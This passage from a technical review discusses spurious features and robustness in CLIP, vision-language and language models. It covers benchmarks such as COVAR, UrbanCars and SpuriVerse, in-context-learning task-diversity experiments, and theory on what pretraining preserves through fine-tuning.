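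Agarwal and colleagues made a new test set, COVAR, to vary one factor at a time. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object on 20 backgrounds. They then changed the size, viewpoint, orientation or position of the objects, producing 396,000 images in total. Changing the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Some of this drop may come from flaws in the edited images, but the share of background-driven errors was also higher on COVAR (15.6%) than on CounterAnimal (6.7%).

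Making the objects smaller cut accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raised the background-driven share to 33.9%. A new viewpoint cut accuracy about as much, to 26.1%, but left the share almost unchanged at 16.8%. CLIP thus relies on backgrounds, most of all when the object is small, but a large drop in accuracy is not enough to show this reliance.

### Model size, data size and curation

On CounterAnimal, larger CLIP models have smaller gaps. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap falls from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14. Training on five times as many images, by replacing LAION-400M with LAION-2B, has a smaller effect, reducing the gap from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. Stricter filtering has a larger effect than adding images. ViT-L/14 has a gap of 9.4 points when trained on DataComp-1B and 10.2 when trained on DFN-2B, two collections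 whose makers discarded low-quality image-caption pairs.

In a much larger comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) reached the same conclusion about filtering but the opposite conclusion about size. They ran two tests of spurious features on 194 public models trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. UrbanCars contains artificial pictures of city and country cars, each on a city or country background and beside an object such as a traffic light or a cow. On both tests, they measured accuracy on the group each model classified least accurately, such as country cars in city scenes.

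| Rank correlation across models | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| With number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| With size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger models scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group, though the larger model did better on this measure in 12 comparisons and worse in 13.

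The difference in tasks may explain why model size helps on CounterAnimal but not on UrbanCars. In CounterAnimal, a model chooses among 1,000 names, and many of its errors come from confusing similar animals. A larger model may close the gap by distinguishing these animals better, even if it relies on the background just as much. UrbanCars has only two answers, so this ability matters less. But a model can do badly on UrbanCars for reasons unrelated to backgrounds. The test describes country cars to the model as trucks, jeeps and pickups, and if these words match most cars too well, the model will misclassify city cars in any scene. This may partly explain why three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on their worst UrbanCars groups.

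Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, while models trained on 2.5 billion unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to curation, but the two averages also cover different architectures. Comparisons with the architecture held fixed also favor the filtered data. These results are better evidence for careful data selection than for diversity, because filtering removes images and nobody measured whether the remaining ones were more varied.

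### A watermark shared by ImageNet and LAION

A small labelled dataset and a sample of the whole web can share the same bias. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, which introduced UrbanCars, that many ImageNet training pictures of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle with the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set has the watermark, and a ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of the images in all classes. LAION also contains many watermarked cartons.

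Li and colleagues measured reliance on the watermark by adding a similar one, with different wording, to every validation image. If a model uses the watermark to identify cartons, its accuracy should rise on cartons and fall on other classes.

| Model | Training data | Change on all classes | Change on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | −26.7 points | +40 points |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | −6.2 | +34 |
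| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | −4.4 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | −4.9 | +12 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | −3.6 | +16 |

The CLIP models rely on the watermark much less than the ImageNet models do. The appropriate comparison is with ViT-L/16, which has a similar architecture. On cartons, the watermark's effect is 34 points for ViT-L/16 and 12 to 16 points for the CLIP models, so it does not disappear even with 2 billion training pairs. The apparent increase from 12 to 16 points means little because each class has 50 validation images, which makes the difference two images.

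The watermark rarely makes CLIP mistake other things for cartons. It raised the probability that CLIP assigned to "carton" by an average of at most 0.03 percentage points over all the images, compared with 7.56 for the ResNet-50. On the carton pictures, it raised this probability by 12 to 14 points for the LAION models, but by only 1.75 for OpenAI's. This pattern is consistent with averaging, because the web has many watermarked pictures of other things, which would make a watermark weak evidence of a carton but still enough to decide a close case. Confirming this would require counting the watermarks in LAION on pictures of cartons and of other things.

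### Searching for associations nobody specified

Tests like these begin with a suspected cue, so they cannot show how many others a model uses. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpected cues inside CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's representation of an image as a sum of a few components out of 30,000. Some components respond to one recognisable thing, such as clip art. They estimated how much each component contributed to a class's score on normal pictures of that class. They then took pictures from outside the class that CLIP matched to it with high confidence, and flagged any component that contributed much more than it did on the normal pictures.

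After inspecting the flagged components by hand, Dreyer and colleagues identified over 220 failure cases of four kinds:

- words with two meanings, such as "crane";
- compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat";
- writing that appears in the picture;
- spurious visual correlations.

Only the last kind clearly involves spurious features in the sense used here. For example, a picture of a construction crane that matches the word "crane" is a labeling problem.

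Dreyer and colleagues then compared two ways of classifying images with the same CLIP encoder: matching the image to a class name, and training a linear classifier on the encoder's output with ImageNet labels. Matching to names was more robust to spurious correlations but less robust to ambiguous words and text in images. Part of its advantage may come from the choice of test cases, which included 50 known artefacts of ImageNet, a dataset that only the linear classifier had trained on.

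A linear classifier trained on CLIP's representation can use only information that the representation contains. If the classifier relies on a spurious feature, then web pretraining didn't remove that feature from the representation, though it may have weakened the feature's link to the class name.

New labels can bring such a feature back into use. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, using a CLIP model adapted to skin images. When they tinted the test images red, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had learned to treat redness as evidence against melanoma. Adding random variation along the direction for redness during training reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from about 21 points to 5.

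*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) searches for associations without looking inside the model. The model ranks pictures that all show the same concept, such as a person, by how well they match the word. If 30% of the people in the full set are smiling but 45% in the top-ranked pictures are, the model associates "person" with smiling. An image-captioning model and a language model supply the list of features to check. The captioning model may have biases too, but if it detects smiles in 80% of smiling faces and falsely reports them in 10% of the others, it reduces a true difference of 15 points to 10.5 without reversing it. This holds only if its error rates are the same for the top-ranked pictures as for the rest.

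For AIMv2, one of the image-text models tested, pictures of Asian women were over-represented by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. In a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 associations across all the models had the same direction as in the first. But a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B ranked smiling people lower than average in the first collection, the opposite of AIMv2. So web-trained models still have such biases, but some depend on the particular dataset or training method rather than on the web as a whole.

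### Models that answer questions about pictures

Large vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model and can answer questions about a picture. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) collected spurious correlations from the mistakes of one such model, GPT-4o, which got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong. When asked to explain its errors, GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of them to spurious features, and people agreed in 194 of those cases. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer that the weather is rainy when the sun is shining.

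For each case, Yang and colleagues generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the case if any of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. The 124 cases they kept form SpuriVerse. These are about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, but the strict selection probably excluded many other cases.

The table gives results for five of the 15 models tested. Guessing would score 40.7%.

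| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the original pictures because they were selected from ones it had already got wrong. The other models also scored below chance on them, so the models tend to make the same mistakes. The generated pictures allow a fairer comparison, but the ordinary questions may also be easier in other ways. Some cases, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, fit the idea of a spurious feature only loosely. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not describe the best models of late 2026.

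The models can often recognize the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to look out for spurious features and describe them before answering, its accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only two points.

They also tested whether training on some spurious correlations protects a model against others. They further trained two models on about 70% of the 124 cases, used 10% to monitor training, and tested the models on the rest.

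| Further training | Qwen: unseen cases | Qwen: ordinary questions | Llama: unseen cases | Llama: ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with misleading features | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Those generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

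In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and replaced ordinary questions with questions about misleading pictures, which covered more and more kinds of spurious correlation. Accuracy rose on unseen kinds and fell on ordinary questions. They conclude that more diverse spurious correlations improve generalisation. But each added kind also increased the number of misleading pictures, so the experiment did not separate the effect of diversity from that of quantity. A better test would keep the number of misleading pictures fixed and spread them over more kinds.

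The lower accuracy on ordinary questions has at least two possible explanations. The models may have stopped using cues that usually help, as IRM stops using colour in Colored MNIST. Or they may have learned to reject whichever answer looks most obvious, since that answer was wrong in every misleading example. The generated pictures without the misleading feature could help distinguish these explanations. A model that had only stopped using the feature should still do well on them, whereas one that rejects obvious answers should do worse than before.

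## Evidence from language models and synthetic pretraining tasks

Nobody can count the environments in a web crawl, so experiments on web images cannot show how a model's robustness depends on the number of environments. Researchers can control that number when they generate the training data, and several groups have done so with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For models trained on real text, the closest evidence comes from experiments that replace one training corpus with another, much as Fang and colleagues did with collections of photographs.

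### Swapping the training text

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually follows. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, fitted curves that relate a model's loss on one dataset to its loss on another. Such a curve is a loss-to-loss scaling law, and it has the form

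$$L_y\approx K\,(L_x-E_x)^{\kappa}+E_y.$$

Here $L_x$ might be the loss on held-out web text and $L_y$ the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach on the two datasets, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Subtracting $E_x$ and $E_y$ turns the curve into a straight line with slope $\kappa$ on logarithmic axes, which makes it the counterpart of accuracy on the line.

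The study used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Changing the pretraining corpus moved the curve a long way, and even removing duplicates from a corpus shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, had a minor effect, as did replacing a transformer with a Mamba network. The model's depth and width, the length of text it processes at once, the learning rate and the weight decay made no noticeable difference. One family of publicly released models did not follow the curve for its corpus. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because these models use the same weights to read and predict tokens.

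The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. Validation loss is averaged over five text corpora, and test loss over five sets of questions. The table also lists two of these sets separately, MMLU (exam questions) and HellaSwag (questions about how everyday situations continue).

| Training corpus | Architecture | Validation loss | Test loss | MMLU | HellaSwag |
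|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama (a transformer) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

For Mamba, switching from FineWeb-Edu to C4 leaves the validation loss almost unchanged but raises the test loss by 0.87. Switching architecture on the same corpus changes the test loss by at most 0.16. About two-thirds of the 0.87 increase comes from MMLU, while the C4 models do slightly better on HellaSwag. The simplest explanation is coverage, since the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu resemble MMLU's exam questions more than the ordinary web pages in C4 do. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the best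 source of image data depended on the test.

These results repeat the finding from images that data matters more than architecture, but they do not measure reliance on spurious features. If a surname usually predicts where someone was born, using it lowers the loss both on web text and on a quiz about famous people. Models that rely on surnames can therefore fall on a smooth curve that shows no sign of the reliance. The corpora also differ in subject matter and filtering, and the study did not measure how diverse each one is.

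Later work treats the relation as established. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (*Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026) call it perplexity-capability correspondence, meaning that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities. They rely on this assumption to draw conclusions about large models from experiments on small ones. The correspondence does not mean that abilities improve smoothly as loss falls. In a review of existing data, Lourie, Hu and Cho (*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, 2025) found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases.

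### A threshold in the number of tasks

Language models can often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how many different tasks a transformer must train on before it can learn unseen tasks this way.

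Each of their tasks is a list of eight weights, $w$. The transformer receives up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight random inputs $x$ and a target $y=w^\top x$ plus noise, and predicts each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew $M$ tasks at random and trained the transformer only on those, with fresh inputs and noise in every sequence. They then tested it on newly drawn tasks.

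There are two natural ways to solve the problem. One is to memorise the $M$ tasks and work out which of them fits the examples. The best estimate of this kind is a weighted average of the memorised tasks,

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that calculates the weights directly from the examples:

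$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs and $y$ lists the targets.

Suppose there is only one weight, the memorised tasks have weights of −1, 0 and 1, and the new task has a weight of 2. After 16 typical examples, the memorising method gives 1, the closest memorised weight, while ridge regression gives about 1.97.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it gradually moved towards ridge regression. To locate a threshold, Raventós and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and increased the number of sequences per task. The extra data made the transformer's predictions less like those of ridge regression with up to 16,384 tasks, and more like them with 32,768 or more. A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

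The transformer had plenty of opportunity to memorise its 32,768 training tasks, because its standard training run contained 128 million sequences, or about 3,900 per task. Memorising would also have given a lower training loss than generalising, because no other tasks appeared in training. The transformer generalised because it did not fully minimise that loss. Something other than the data must have favoured the right solution, as the *ZIN* theorem implies for invariant features.

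The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 weights to 66,000 for 32, or around 2,000 tasks per weight. The theorems of Rosenfeld and colleagues require only about one environment per dimension, though for a different problem. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, lowered the threshold. Making the small transformer wider or deeper raised it, so a larger model may need more varied data before it stops memorising.

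More recent theory suggests that the benefit can be temporary. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study artificial documents, each generated from one of $D$ topics. A topic is a list of probabilities for the $K$ words in a vocabulary. For a document on a new topic, the best a model can do is to count words and add one to each count:

$$\frac{\text{number of times the word has appeared}+1}{\text{number of words so far}+K}.$$

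With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that has appeared 15 times among the first 96 has a predicted probability of 16/128, or 12.5%. A model does better on a document from a training topic if it has memorised the $D$ topics and can identify which one the document is on.

The counting rule belongs to a family of rules with about $K^2$ parameters, where $K$ is the number of words, while $D$ topics have about $DK$ parameters. With 32 words and 512 topics, that is 1,024 parameters against 16,384. The counting rule therefore needs less data, and a model learns it first. Once the number of training tokens is well above $DK$, the model memorises the topics and its loss on new topics rises again. Trained transformers went through these stages at about the predicted amounts of data. With more topics, they used the counting rule for longer but still eventually memorised the topics.

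This does not quite contradict the earlier experiments, in which training the small transformer four times as long did not change its threshold. Those runs may have been too short to reach the later stage, or regression may behave differently. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) somewhat supports the idea of a threshold. In its model, the loss on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks and falls steadily when there are more. For a web-trained model, one would need to compare the amount of training text with the number of "topics" on the web, but Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks.

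### Tasks and environments

A task in these experiments resembles an environment because it has its own joint distribution of inputs and labels. The learner also sees data from many tasks without task identifiers. Each sequence comes from a single task, so the transformer can infer the task from context, as in ICRM.

Colored MNIST and the regression experiments differ, however, in what stays constant. Colored MNIST has one stable feature, shape, whereas in the regression experiments all eight weights change from task to task, so every input is a spurious feature. A method that kept only invariant features would discard all eight inputs and always predict zero. The procedure for calculating the weights from examples stays constant, and a successful transformer has to learn it.

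The transformer also receives correct answers for the earlier examples in the new task, whereas CLIP receives none when it classifies a single photograph. The threshold of 16,000 tasks therefore estimates how much variety a model needs before it learns to adapt, and it cannot be converted into the number of websites that would make CLIP ignore grass. The nearest equivalent to a spurious feature is the memorised list of tasks, which improves predictions throughout training but worsens them on new tasks. Pooled training can make a model stop relying on such a list, but this supports the invariance explanation only by analogy.

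### How widely the tasks must spread

Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same distribution. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained on only part of the range of tasks. Each task has ten weights whose squares add up to one, so it is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained on points within a certain angle of a fixed pole and tested on the whole sphere, including the opposite pole.

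Transformers trained on a narrow cap around the pole of a sphere did well only within that cap. When the cap extended to about 120°, they did equally well everywhere on the sphere. With noise in the targets, the cap had to extend to about 135° for this to happen. Changing the number of layers from two to ten, or changing the number of weights, made no difference to the transition.

A cap of 120° spans two-thirds of the range of angles, but it covers 75% of a sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. At 135°, the cap covers over 99% in ten dimensions. The transformers did extrapolate, since the tasks near the opposite pole were at least 55° from any training task, but full success required training on nearly all of the possible tasks. Transformers trained on a cap of 45°, under 1% of the sphere, had partial success, doing better near the opposite pole than the best estimator that assumes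 all tasks lie within the cap.

Adding more tasks did not make up for a narrow spread of tasks. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 transformers, varying the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048 and the size of the cap containing them from 15° to 180°. Transformers trained on too few tasks failed on all new ones. Those trained on many tasks in a narrow cap handled new tasks inside it but failed outside it. They succeeded everywhere only when the tasks were both numerous and widely spread. The 1,000 imaginary websites that differed in only one respect had the same limitation.

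Even a wide spread of pretraining tasks helps only with some kinds of novelty. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a transformer given examples of an unfamiliar kind of function tends to fit them with a kind it learned in pretraining. Theoretical guarantees differ in how much coverage they assume. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) proves that a pretrained transformer can remain accurate when the mixture of tasks changes. The bound depends on the chi-squared divergence between the test and pretraining mixtures, which is infinite if the test includes tasks with zero probability in pretraining. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) defines diversity through low-dimensional subspaces of tasks and shows that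 this diversity can allow success even on tasks with zero probability in training.

### Rare tasks and the amount of data

Training on unusual tasks prepares a model for unusual tests, but it has a cost. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyse an ideal predictor that starts from the pretraining distribution of tasks, $\pi$, and updates it with each example. After $T$ examples of a task $\theta^\star$, the main term in their bound on its error is proportional to

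$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^\star)}.$$

The predictor thus learns a task more slowly if the task was less likely in pretraining. This slowdown is smaller with heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. For a task ten standard deviations from the centre, the logarithm is about 51 under a normal distribution and 9.7 under a heavy-tailed one with the same variance (Student's $t$ with three degrees of freedom). The heavy-tailed distribution therefore needs about a fifth as many examples to make the main term equally small.

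However, extreme tasks make a limited sample less representative. A second theorem implies that heavier tails require more pretraining tasks for reliable performance. In regression experiments with unlimited tasks, transformers trained on light-tailed distributions did best on small shifts, and those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best on large ones. With few tasks, the heavy-tailed distributions lost their advantage on large shifts.

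Strong dependence between the items in a sequence also increases the number of tasks needed. Azizian and Hasan tested this on random processes in which earlier values influence later ones. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when the dependence was strong and barely changed it when the dependence was weak. Words in a document depend strongly on the words before them, so text may need more variety than these numerical tasks. Azizian and Hasan suggest that a long-tailed mixture of text would involve the same trade-off, but their experiments use only numerical data.

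### Surnames and birthplaces

These synthetic tasks contain no cue like colour or grass that a model could use in place of the right answer. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used surnames as such a cue in text. They generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people with six attributes, including birth city, university and employer. With probability $\rho$, an attribute took the value they had assigned to the person's surname, and otherwise it was random.

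They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on 50 differently worded texts about each of 10,000 of these people. They then trained the models to answer questions about people covered in those texts and to reply "I don't know" about anyone else. As $\rho$ rose, the models recalled fewer facts about the people in the texts and replied "I don't know" less often about the others. The larger models did no better.

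Methods for detecting false answers also worked less well, because they rely on signs of uncertainty in the model's probabilities or internal activations, and a model that guesses from a surname shows few such signs. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the profiles to SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on ordinary text.

The 50 texts about each person differ only in wording. All pair the same surname with the same city, so they provide no evidence that the surname is unreliable. The rate $\rho$ is constant within each training set, so each set is a single environment with respect to this association. The experiment therefore shows that plentiful and varied text can preserve a spurious association, but it doesn't test whether sources with different values of $\rho$ would remove it. The models' confidence is also partly justified, because if $\rho$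 is 0.9 and unknown people follow the same pattern, a guess based on the surname is right at least 90% of the time.

To look for the same effect in existing models, Wang and colleagues put short factual questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models. They measured how often the people, places and things in each question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When this overlap was greater, the models reported higher confidence and gave the same answer more often. For the two smaller models, most detection methods were barely better than chance on the answers with the most overlap. But overlap is a loose measure of spurious correlation, because related things also appear in the same articles.

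### Sentence structure and subject area

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studied a less obvious cue, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. A model correctly answered "France" when asked "Where is Paris located?" It also answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

To control the association, they took OLMo-2 models already trained on about 3 trillion tokens and fine-tuned them on 21,606 sentences made from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence structure. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models completed a fact correctly.

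| Model size | Usual structure | Structure from another subject area | Usual structure, key words replaced by opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 42% | 90% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 51% | 90% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 40% | 93% |

The fine-tuning data tied each type of fact to a single structure. Changing that structure roughly halved accuracy, while reversing the meaning hardly affected it. Pretraining on varied text did not stop the models from learning the link between fact type and structure, and larger models were no less affected.

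The size of the effect partly reflects the study's design. Shaib and colleagues used sentences that say only that one thing is associated with another, to avoid giving away the subject. These sentences don't specify whether the answer should be a country or a genre, so their structure is a reasonable clue to which fact is wanted. The results would be more worrying if the models had still followed the structure when the sentences stated the relation clearly.

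Shaib and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning them, using prompt templates from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions and answers. With words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B classified the sentiment of short messages with 85% accuracy on templates it associated with the task and 48% on others. For GPT-4o, the figures were 69% and 36%. OLMo-2-7B had trained on FlanV2, but they acknowledge that it is unknown whether GPT-4o had. They counted a template as associated with a task if the model answered it correctly in its original wording. A model that has already failed a template is likely to fail it again after a few words change, whatever the reason for the first failure, so this way of choosing the groups exaggerates the gap, as in CounterAnimal.

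### Removing a known cue at test time

If pretraining leaves a spurious association in place, a user may still be able to cancel its effect. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each text so that only the suspected cue changes, then average the original model's predictions over the versions. If a toxicity filter relies on grammar, for example, a user would average its scores for grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a comment.

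They prove that some weighted average of this kind is the best predictor that ignores the cue. However, the right weights depend on how the cue and the label were related in the training data, and in general one cannot recover those weights from the trained model and unlabelled test examples. Matton and colleagues' method chooses among several weightings, and it performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data in which the cue was balanced. The user must still know which cue to change.

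## What remains after fine-tuning, and what this means for learned goals

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before using it, on data much narrower than the web. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an abrupt shift in language model training, from broad pretraining text to narrower sets of instructions or preferences. Fine-tuning a model on one hospital's X-rays adds that hospital's biases, however many websites the model learned from earlier. So even if pretraining taught a model to recognize cows without relying on grass, web data could substitute for many training environments only if that ability survived fine-tuning on images where every cow stands on grass.

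### What the starting weights can change

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, worked out what can survive in a simple case, logistic regression. The learner has inputs $x$ and labels $y=\pm1$, and uses gradient descent to find weights $w$ that minimise

$$L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\log\left(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x}\right).$$

Pretraining affects only the starting weights, $w_{init}$. The fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace $W$ with fewer dimensions than the whole input space, because some features never vary in the fine-tuning data. Every gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to the weights, so it cannot change the part of the weights that is orthogonal to $W$. Inside $W$, gradient descent reaches the same solution from any start, provided that the loss has a minimum. The final weights are therefore

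$$\hat w=w^\star+\mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}w_{init},$$

where $w^\star$ depends only on the fine-tuning data.

Suppose a classifier is fine-tuned to tell cats from dogs, using only photographs taken by day. The animal's shape agrees with the label 80% of the time, the setting (indoors for cats, outdoors for dogs) agrees 90% of the time, and shape and setting are independent given the label. With both coded as $\pm1$, fine-tuning gives shape a weight of $\ln 4\approx1.39$ and setting a weight of $\ln 9\approx2.20$. The classifier therefore calls an indoor dog a cat, even if pretraining had reduced the weight on setting to zero.

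A third feature, darkness, is 0 by day and 1 at night, and fine-tuning never changes its weight. If pretraining left that weight at zero, the classifier works as well at night as by day. But if the weight started at a random value of 4, the classifier would call every animal at night a cat, because shape and setting together can contribute at most 3.59 in the other direction.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues draw a rule of thumb from this result: pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning data, but it does not correct biases in those data. They call a shift "in-support" if the fine-tuning distribution could reasonably have produced every test input, and "out-of-support" otherwise. Reversing the link between cats and indoor settings is in-support, since the fine-tuning data already include some indoor dogs. Moving from day to night is out-of-support.

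### Testing the rule on neural networks

The theorem does not cover neural networks, where pretraining also shapes the features the final classifier receives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore altered ImageNet in four ways. They fine-tuned two pretrained vision transformers, one of them CLIP, and compared each with the same architecture trained from scratch.

| Difference between fine-tuning and test images | Type of shift | Effective robustness from pretraining |
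|---|---|---|
| A tint matches the label in fine-tuning but not in the test | In-support | Close to zero |
| Classes have different frequencies | In-support | Close to zero |
| Random tints appear only in the test | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Images are upside down only in the test | Out-of-support | Substantial |

The results for the in-support shifts stayed close to zero as the strength of the bias varied, and all three fine-tuning procedures gave the same pattern.

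Natural shifts mix the two types, so they trained a classifier to separate test images that look like ImageNet from those that do not. Across 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet, effective robustness was much higher on the ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R images that do not look like ImageNet than on those that do. On ImageNetV2, which resembles ImageNet throughout, no model gained more than 1.8 points of effective robustness, although the largest had a billion parameters and had trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. Pretraining could still have raised raw accuracy on all these tests.

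The rule seems to conflict with the earlier finding that pretrained language models generalise better from the few fine-tuning examples that contradict a spurious pattern. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also count this as extrapolation, from a handful of counterexamples to many unseen ones. On this reading, pretraining makes counterexamples more useful but cannot replace them.

They used this in an experiment on hair colour. In CelebA, 24% of the women and only 2% of the men are blond. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA had little effective robustness on its worst group. They then built a small dataset from photographs of women alone, pairing each photograph with a copy edited to change only the hair colour. Fine-tuning on 64 of these pictures made the same CLIP model accurate and robust, on men as well as women. Networks trained from scratch on the edited pictures also became robust, but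 remained much less accurate even with many more examples.

Pretraining thus reduced how many kinds of people the fine-tuning data had to include, but the researchers still had to break the link between gender and hair colour by hand.

### Quantity and diversity in pretraining

Even if pretraining only helps with extrapolation, diversity could still be the source of that benefit. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, using iWildCam, the wildlife task on which ImageNet pretraining had moved models onto a different line. They pretrained networks on many versions of a dataset, fine-tuned them all on about 130,000 wildlife photographs, and compared their accuracy at familiar and unfamiliar cameras. They measured accuracy with the macro F1 score, which gives rare species as much weight as common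 ones.

| What they changed in pretraining | Effect on robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Number of images | 25,000 images helped noticeably and more helped further, but 5,000 did no better than training from scratch |
| Detail of the labels | Merging 1,000 classes into 232 had a slight cost, and even 5 broad classes beat training from scratch |
| Meaning of the labels | Classes of objects worked as well as classes of animals |
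| Variety within each class | Using 4, 8 or 12 subclasses per class gave similar results |
| Number of classes, with the total number of images fixed | Four times as many classes made no difference |
| Source | ImageNet and iNaturalist were about equal, and abstract fractal patterns helped less |

Quantity mattered most. This is compatible with the earlier finding that random subsets of ImageNet leave models on the same line, because extra images in those experiments only added more of the same distribution, whereas here they come from outside the fine-tuning distribution. A larger random sample also contains a wider variety of scenes, so diversity may account for part of the effect of quantity.

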